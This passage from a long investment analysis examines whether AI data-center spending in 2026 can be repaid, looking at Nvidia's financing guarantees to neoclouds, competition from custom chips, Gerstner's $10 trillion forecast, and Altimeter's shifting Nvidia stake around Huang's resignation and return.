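Yearly write-offs also grow as spending accumulates. Suppose capex is $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion every year after, and owners write it off over five years. The yearly cost is then $500 billion in 2027, $800 billion in 2028 and $1.1 trillion in 2029. If the steps in Gerstner's path are meant as years, revenue would be $450 billion, $800 billion and nearly $1 trillion. That would roughly cover the write-offs, with nothing left for running costs or profit. The shortfall would be smaller because buildings last longer than the equipment, and because hyperscalers use part of the capacity for their own advertising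 and search, which labs don't have to pay for. Still, a trillion dollars of revenue is closer to the minimum than to a comfortable target.

Gerstner thinks the market is big enough. According to 许, he called knowledge work, advertising, software and business workflows together the largest potential market in history, and said that about 4 percent of it, or $1.2 trillion, would absorb all current AI capex. This implies a market of $30 trillion, which Wallstreetcn describes as white-collar work. That would be more than a quarter of world output, using Kim's figure of about $110 trillion, and more than half of all wages if wages are about half of output. This is high for white-collar pay alone, but not absurd once advertising and software are included.

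The 4 percent is harder to accept because it is a share of wages, not of the work. Businesses switch to AI largely because it is cheaper. If an AI system charges a tenth of what a person would cost, it has to do 40 percent of the work to collect 4 percent of the wages. If it charges half, it has to do 8 percent. Gerstner cited Uber and the data software company Snowflake, which plan to grow by about 20 and 30 percent without adding staff. These examples show how AI could slow hiring, but a company that saves on wages won't pay all of the savings to an AI lab.

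And $1.2 trillion is less than the $1.5 trillion of capex that Gerstner expects for 2027 alone. Matthieu Courtecuisse, who runs the consulting firm Sia, said at the same Milken Institute conference (2026) that $1 trillion of capex requires $5 trillion of revenue. If he meant total revenue over the assets' five-year life, that is $1 trillion a year, close to Gerstner's target. If he meant $5 trillion every year, AI would need about 17 percent of the $30 trillion.

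### Chip life and wasted tokens

Critics of the boom have long pointed out that lenders accept chips as collateral even though chips lose value. Bulls reply that old chips hold their value as long as compute is scarce. Tang said in June that everyone had expected the price of compute to fall steadily, but it had risen in 2026. While the price keeps rising, a four-year-old chip can still earn more than it costs to run.

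This reply is in tension with another part of the bullish case, the shortage of electricity. Owners who can't get more power have a strong reason to replace working chips, because new ones produce many more tokens from the same amount of power. If Huang is right about how much cheaper tokens have become since Hopper, a Hopper chip is now a poor use of scarce power. Chips may therefore stay in use longest where power is plentiful, and owners who are short of power should plan on something closer to the three-year case.

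According to Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya says that customers get no return on their AI spending and that it is "all just token maxing", meaning that they run up token use for its own sake. Gerstner conceded that some of the money is wasted, including at Altimeter. But he asked why millions of separate businesses and consumers would all make the same choice if it didn't help them, and he called their behavior the best evidence that the revenue will last.

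Spending by customers who pay monthly is decent evidence of demand because they can stop in any month. That makes them a better guide than the hyperscalers of 2024, who were buying in advance. But these customers could still be making a shared mistake, as the venture firms did in 1998. Renewals after a year or two of use would be more convincing than first purchases, and most business customers have not been spending heavily for that long.

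### Nvidia's guarantees and the neoclouds

Gurley's concern about seller financing has become much more concrete since 2024. By its July 2026 quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to a count by the news site The Information (described in Parekh, 2026, *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*). Nvidia has agreed to pay some landlords if their tenants default and has promised to buy some of the capacity itself. It has also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI cloud providers, and it owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In August it joined Wall Street firms in a push to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure, which Huang discussed on CNBC (2026).

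Nvidia partly finances some of its own chip sales. It invests in a neocloud, which uses the investment to borrow more and spends the loan on Nvidia's chips. In one early case, Nvidia also agreed to rent its own chips back from CoreWeave for $1.3 billion.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that the "risk is limited" because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers and the commitments would not all come due at once. That reasoning holds if one neocloud fails because of bad management, but it is much weaker if many fail because demand has dropped, since there would then be few other customers to take the chips. The $164.5 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia could probably survive paying a good part of it, with revenue of $96 billion in that quarter alone. Lost sales are the larger danger, since customers other than the hyperscalers, mostly neoclouds and big companies,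 brought in about $40 billion that quarter, or 45 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue.

In October 2026 investors began to doubt the neoclouds. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15 to 20 percent in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent. Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had reportedly sought $5 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, withdrew its stock market listing, and Nvidia began talks about investing more in it. In a Barclays survey later that month, only 60 percent of investors saw AI financing as a problem (Rijo, 2026, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*).

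If the builder in the one-gigawatt example had to borrow the full $60 billion at 15 percent, first-year interest would be $9 billion, more than the $8 billion left over in the first case at $20 billion of revenue. The same data center could therefore be a good investment for Microsoft but a bad one for a neocloud. Loans backed by chips or by a strong tenant cost less than 15 percent, which is why Nvidia's guarantees are valuable to the companies that get them.

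Circular financing can inflate chip sales for a while, but it inflates labs' revenue from customers much less. Some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money on tokens, so lab revenue has some of the same problem. Gerstner uses lab revenue as his test, and it is still a better one than Nvidia's sales.

### Interest rates, regulation and power

Gerstner listed three risks at the summit. He treated interest rates as the most immediate because market prices implied an over 90 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the next day. Higher rates make data centers more expensive to finance and shares less attractive. He warned that stock prices would come under heavy pressure if the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.5 percent.

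Gerstner expected the regulatory process to be messy but to avoid extreme outcomes, and he supported Elon Musk's proposal for peer review of AI models. He worried that regulators might disrupt the labs' stock market listings, but Anthropic's went ahead in November.

The third risk is power. Dylan Patel's forecast of 43 gigawatts for 2027 would add more capacity in one year than the United States now has, by the figures in 许's report. At Baker's price it would cost about $2.6 trillion, so Gerstner's lower forecast also makes the financing problem smaller. He thinks 25 gigawatts would be enough for the labs to meet their 2027 revenue targets. Slow construction protects the owners of finished data centers from a glut, but it hurts anyone who has already paid for chips and is waiting for a building with electricity, because the chips age whether or not they are running. In October, Microsoft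 cut its planned capex by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

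## Why Nvidia would keep the profits, and what Altimeter did with its shares

The electricity shortage that delays many data centers is also central to Gerstner's case for Nvidia. A data center's revenue is its watts, times the tokens it produces per watt, times the price per token. An owner who can't get more power or set the market price of tokens can raise revenue only by choosing a chip that produces more tokens per watt.

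Huang took this argument to its extreme in the September 2025 BG2 interview. In the transcript, Singju Post's *NVIDIA* (2025), Gerstner brought up Huang's claim that customers would still buy Nvidia's chips even if rivals gave theirs away. Huang explained that the land, power and building already cost $15 billion, apparently per gigawatt, so a free chip saves only part of the bill. If it produces half as many tokens per watt, the owner loses half the revenue.

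Huang then said that Blackwell, Nvidia's 2025 generation, was 30 times better than the older Hopper. "Let's pretend somebody else's ASIC is Hopper," he said. (An ASIC, or custom chip, is designed for a narrower set of tasks than a GPU.) This is the weak step, because a customer compares Nvidia's newest chip with Google's newest, and that gap may be much smaller than 30-fold.

An example shows how large the gap has to be. Chip A stands for Nvidia's and has Baker's costs for one gigawatt, which are $35 billion for chips and $25 billion for everything else. The other numbers are invented. Chip A produces 15 million tokens a year per watt. Chip B costs $15 billion per gigawatt and produces 10 million. Tokens sell for $2 per million, and both chips last five years. The amount in the last column still has to cover electricity, staff and interest.

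| Case | Capacity | Five-year revenue | Cost of site and chips | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 1 GW | $150 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| Chip B | 1 GW | $100 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Chip B, free | 1 GW | $100 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion |
| Chip B, improved to 13.5 million tokens per watt | 1 GW | $135 billion | $40 billion | $95 billion |
| Original chip B, with more power available | 1.5 GW | $150 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion |

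Huang's claim holds in the third row, where chip A beats a free chip B by $15 billion. But chip B would beat chip A if it produced more than about 77 percent as many tokens per watt when free, or about 87 percent at its normal price. In the last row power is plentiful, so the owner builds a bigger site with the cheaper chip and does about as well. Nvidia's high price therefore depends on electricity staying scarce as well as on its chips staying ahead.

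Nvidia could match the improved chip B by charging $5 billion less per gigawatt. This would lower its gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, from about 75 percent to 71 percent and reduce its gross profit by about a fifth. Nvidia would keep the customer but earn less, so we can't judge from its market share alone whether it is keeping the profits.

### CUDA, yearly releases and whole systems

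Huang credits Nvidia's lead to what he calls extreme co-design. Transistors no longer improve much from year to year, so a new chip alone brings only a modest gain. Nvidia redesigns the GPU, CPU, networking chips and software together and tunes them as one machine, so a rival with an excellent chip still has only one of the parts.

In 2024 Nvidia also began releasing a new generation every year. Gerstner said a competitor had told him this pace made it almost impossible to keep up, partly because suppliers who can see three years of Nvidia's plans commit their factories to Nvidia. Huang added that a customer might have to place a $50 billion order, and that few would do so for a design nobody had yet run at scale.

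Nvidia also has CUDA, its software platform for programming its GPUs. Researchers keep changing how models work, and Huang argued that CUDA lets them test each new idea on the chips they already have. It also discourages customers from leaving, since they would have to rewrite and retest their code for another chip.

CUDA probably protects Nvidia best when customers have many different programs and few specialist engineers. A frontier lab, by contrast, runs a small number of models, spends billions on compute, and can afford to rewrite its most important code, increasingly with the help of its own coding models. This is a problem for Nvidia if Anthropic and OpenAI take about half of the capacity built in 2027, as Gerstner expects. Phillips (2026) reported in *Forget the Chip Itself* that Huang spent most of Nvidia's May 2026 earnings call arguing that the chip was no longer the company's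 most important asset.

### Custom chips and AMD

Google began designing its custom chip, the TPU, before there was much of a market for AI chips, and Huang spoke of it with respect in 2025. Amazon also has its own chip, Trainium, and Anthropic relies heavily on both companies. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, along with access to SpaceX's GPUs. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors it could run on chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as on Trainium and TPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO S-1 quietly undermines Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026).

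OpenAI has spread its orders too. On BG2 in June 2026, Gerstner and his guests counted ten gigawatts with Nvidia, ten with Broadcom, six with AMD and one with Cerebras. They put Nvidia's share at about 30 percent, though ten out of 27 is 37 percent. The speaker labeled Baker in The Transcript Desk's transcript thought Nvidia was very unlikely to end up with so small a share "in a watt-constrained world", and warned that these were only paper commitments.

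Tang answered that investors had expected Nvidia to lose a lot of market share and it hadn't. He thought it had probably gained share, excluding Anthropic, which had hardly used its chips. He expected large companies to use custom chips for some of their internal work and Nvidia to remain the main supplier to everyone else. Excluding Anthropic is convenient, since it is one of the two labs that Gerstner expects to dominate. But by then Anthropic was also moving toward Nvidia's chips through its leases from SpaceX. Pauline Yang, another Altimeter partner, called Nvidia "a key partner for Anthropic" in late May, according to Podcast Digest's *CNBC Squawk on the Street with Pauline Yang* (2026).

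The group on BG2 was impressed by Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, but noted that it has to run cooler than Nvidia's GPUs. The extra cooling uses power, a serious drawback where power is scarce. Gerstner also doubted that designing chips was the best use of OpenAI's time, because he thought the race to superintelligence might be over in two or three years.

Baker suggested that Nvidia could fight back by releasing an open model as good as the labs' best. The labs would then earn less and might be unable to pay for their own chips. In November, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The purchase would strengthen Nvidia's position in open models, whatever the reason for it.

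Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 25 October allow a rough check on Tang's view. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, about 71 percent more than a year earlier. The capex of the four largest rose 84 percent over nearly the same period, so Nvidia may have received a slightly smaller share of that spending. The comparison is loose because capex also includes buildings, and Nvidia may count more than four companies as hyperscalers. Sales to all other data center customers, including the neoclouds that Nvidia helps to finance, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. These results are consistent with Tang's division of the market, and with Nvidia losing some share at the companies that design their own chips.

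### The $10 trillion forecast

In September 2025, when Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion, Gerstner predicted that it would probably be the first company worth $10 trillion. He repeated the forecast on CNBC on 4 May 2026 and said it might take two or three years, according to Podcast Digest's *CNBC Scott Wapner with Brad Gerstner at Milken Global* (2026). The shares cost about $195, which was less than they had cost six months earlier, although Nvidia had $1 trillion in forward orders. Gerstner thought the shares were far too cheap at 13 to 14 times earnings, even if Nvidia was "giving up a few share points to Trainium or TPUs".

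The earnings in that ratio must be a forecast. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so a price of $195 at 13.5 times earnings implies a yearly profit of about $350 billion. Even the October quarter's profit, $65.3 billion by the figures in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), comes to only $261 billion at an annual rate.

At 13.5 times earnings, Nvidia would need about $740 billion of yearly profit to be worth $10 trillion. At 20 times, it would need $500 billion, which would take almost $890 billion of revenue at the October quarter's profit margin. If all of the $1.5 trillion that Gerstner expects for 2027 capex went into data centers at Baker's prices, about $875 billion would go to chips. That is slightly less than Nvidia would need, even if it collected all of it and left nothing for Google, Broadcom or AMD. For the forecast to come true, capex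 would have to rise well above $1.5 trillion by 2028 or 2029, or investors would have to pay more than 20 times earnings. Gerstner may be right about that.

### The stake in Altimeter's filings

Altimeter's 13F filings show a large Nvidia stake throughout this period. The figures through June 2026 come from HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP's holdings in NVIDIA Corporation*, and the September figures come from Agent402.

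| Date | Nvidia shares | Value | Share of reported holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | 7.8 million | $947 million | 14.0% |
| 31 December 2024 | 7.8 million | $1.1 billion | 19.0% |
| 31 March 2025 | 7.2 million | $775 million | 15.6% |
| 30 June 2025 | 8.3 million | $1.3 billion | 18.8% |
| 30 September 2025 | 7.6 million | $1.4 billion | 18.8% |
| 31 December 2025 | 8.1 million | $1.5 billion | 22.7% |
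| 31 March 2026 | 9.3 million | $1.6 billion | 28.6% |
| 30 June 2026 | 9.4 million | $1.9 billion | 19.2% |
| 30 September 2026 | 10,006,069 | $2.29 billion | 22.2% |

Altimeter sold about 9 percent of its Nvidia shares in the quarter of the DeepSeek scare and then bought more than it had sold. In the second quarter of 2026, it bought a few more shares and the price rose, but Nvidia's weight in Altimeter's 13F fell by a third because the total value of the listed holdings grew from about $5.7 billion to $9.8 billion. A falling percentage in a 13F therefore doesn't prove that a fund sold shares.

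The filings are also out of date when they appear, since managers have 45 days after a quarter ends to submit them. Altimeter Capital Management's *Form 13F-HR* (2025) reports its holdings at the end of March, but the SEC did not receive it until 15 May.

### The letter and the interview

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026. He had faced reports about his personal relationships, and the board was investigating reports that a foreign-intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

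The next day, Gerstner published a letter to the board that he and Baker had signed. It asked for "a slow, measured, and deliberate process" and for the board to consider Huang's possible return, according to *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Ya Libnan. The letter didn't ask the board to reinstate Huang immediately, though Baker separately supported a petition that did. News reports described Altimeter as a major shareholder based on its June filing, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open* (2026) pointed out that the filing didn't show what the firm owned when Gerstner sent the letter.

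On 16 November, three days after the letter, Gerstner said on CNBC that Altimeter had cut Nvidia from a large position to a small one over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary. Neither the summary nor Lange quotes him on the cut, so "over the year" may be a paraphrase.

Gerstner's main long-term concern was CUDA. According to the summary, Anthropic's investor day had shown that CUDA's hold on customers was weakening, and AMD stood to benefit. He also called new export rules a headwind. That same day, the US government restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies, according to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026). Huang had said in 2025 that Nvidia once held 95 percent of the Chinese market, but Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from selling data center compute there. The new rule is therefore more likely to hurt Nvidia's sales to cloud companies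 elsewhere that rent its chips to Chinese customers.

The third problem was Huang, whom Gerstner described as having been "pushed out". Despite these problems, Gerstner thought Nvidia's execution was secure for six quarters, or until about the spring of 2028. Nvidia's supply agreements support his view. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and it is paying for chip-packaging lines through mid-2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Locks In Supply Chain Capacity for AI Buildout Through Mid-2029* (2026). But the commitments equal more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate, and Nvidia would still owe its suppliers if customers cut their orders.

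None of these reasons involves a fall in demand for compute. Gerstner was moving money from the chip supplier to the labs, most visibly through the $5 billion order for Anthropic stock that he announced in the same interview. "It's where the trade is going," he said, as quoted in International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026).

In 2023, Gerstner compared the AI labs to the search companies of 1998, when nearly every investor picked a loser. He later said, "This is Google 2005," meaning that investors could now identify the winners. Owning Nvidia made sense while he couldn't tell which lab would win, but it makes less sense if he now can. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to "capture the lion's share of the economic value", which would leave less for Nvidia than he used to expect.

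The comparison has problems. Gerstner names two winners, whereas search had only one, and Google's Gemini also has a billion users and plenty of money. As recently as May, he expected several companies to share the profits from business customers, as happens in cloud computing. The profits also haven't moved to the labs yet. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, while Anthropic made an operating loss in its third quarter.

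### A small position and ten million shares

On the day of the interview, Altimeter filed its 13F for the end of September. It listed 592,480 more Nvidia shares than in June, and Nvidia was still Altimeter's largest position. There are at least three ways to reconcile this with what Gerstner said.

Altimeter may have sold after 30 September. If "large" and "small" mean Gerstner's 90 and 30 percent, it would have had to sell about 6.7 million shares in six and a half weeks. Nvidia is traded heavily enough to make that easy, but such a quick sale fits poorly with a reduction "over the year". The shares closed at $156.37 on 16 November, down from about $221 a month earlier, so selling 6.7 million shares at the earlier price would have avoided a loss of about $430 million.

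Altimeter may also have kept the shares and hedged them with either short positions that the filing doesn't show or its put on a semiconductor fund. Gerstner could then call Nvidia a small position because he was counting only the exposure left after hedging, which would fit a gradual reduction.

Or Nvidia may have become a smaller part of Altimeter's portfolio without any sale, because the rest of the portfolio grew, although "trimming" would be an odd word for that. The Nvidia stake was 22 percent of the listed shares in the filing but about 12 percent of the $18.75 billion that Altimeter reported managing in 2026. Gerstner said in the spring that 25 percent of the portfolio was in the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the first two are Korean companies whose home-listed shares a 13F omits. The filing also excluded Altimeter's private stake in Anthropic, whose value rose from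 $380 billion in an earlier funding round to about $1.5 trillion at its listing price.

More than one of these explanations could be true. A milder version of the same puzzle arose in June, when Gerstner said Altimeter had gone from "large" to "medium-small". He was talking about the firm's overall exposure, but the filing for the end of that month showed slightly more Nvidia shares and a much higher total value of reported holdings.

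### Nvidia's results and Huang's return

The day after the interview, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, up 103 percent from a year earlier and 20 percent from the previous quarter. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, which has an extra week. If sales are even from week to week, that is about $121 billion for a quarter of normal length, an increase of only 4 percent. Nvidia beat its previous forecast by 7 percent, and doing so again would bring the increase to about 12 percent, still well below the October quarter's 20 percent.

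Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent. Price cuts to hold off rivals could cause this, but so could more expensive memory or the cost of starting Vera Rubin production. If the margin recovers once Vera Rubin is in full production, competition was probably not the cause.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Drops 6.6% as AI-Complex Selling Hits Partners* (2026) noted. This removed one of Gerstner's three concerns a week after he raised it. It may also be bad for Anthropic, because Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion argues that Huang, who is on good terms with the White House, will push for open models and against export bans, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the opposite on both. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's return at Nvidia spells trouble for Anthropic* (2026) summarizes her argument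 and reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price within a week. The shares were listed at $83 and opened at $111.50 on their first day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Debut and What It Means for AI Spending* (2026). Any stock that Altimeter bought in the offering was therefore briefly worth less than it had paid.
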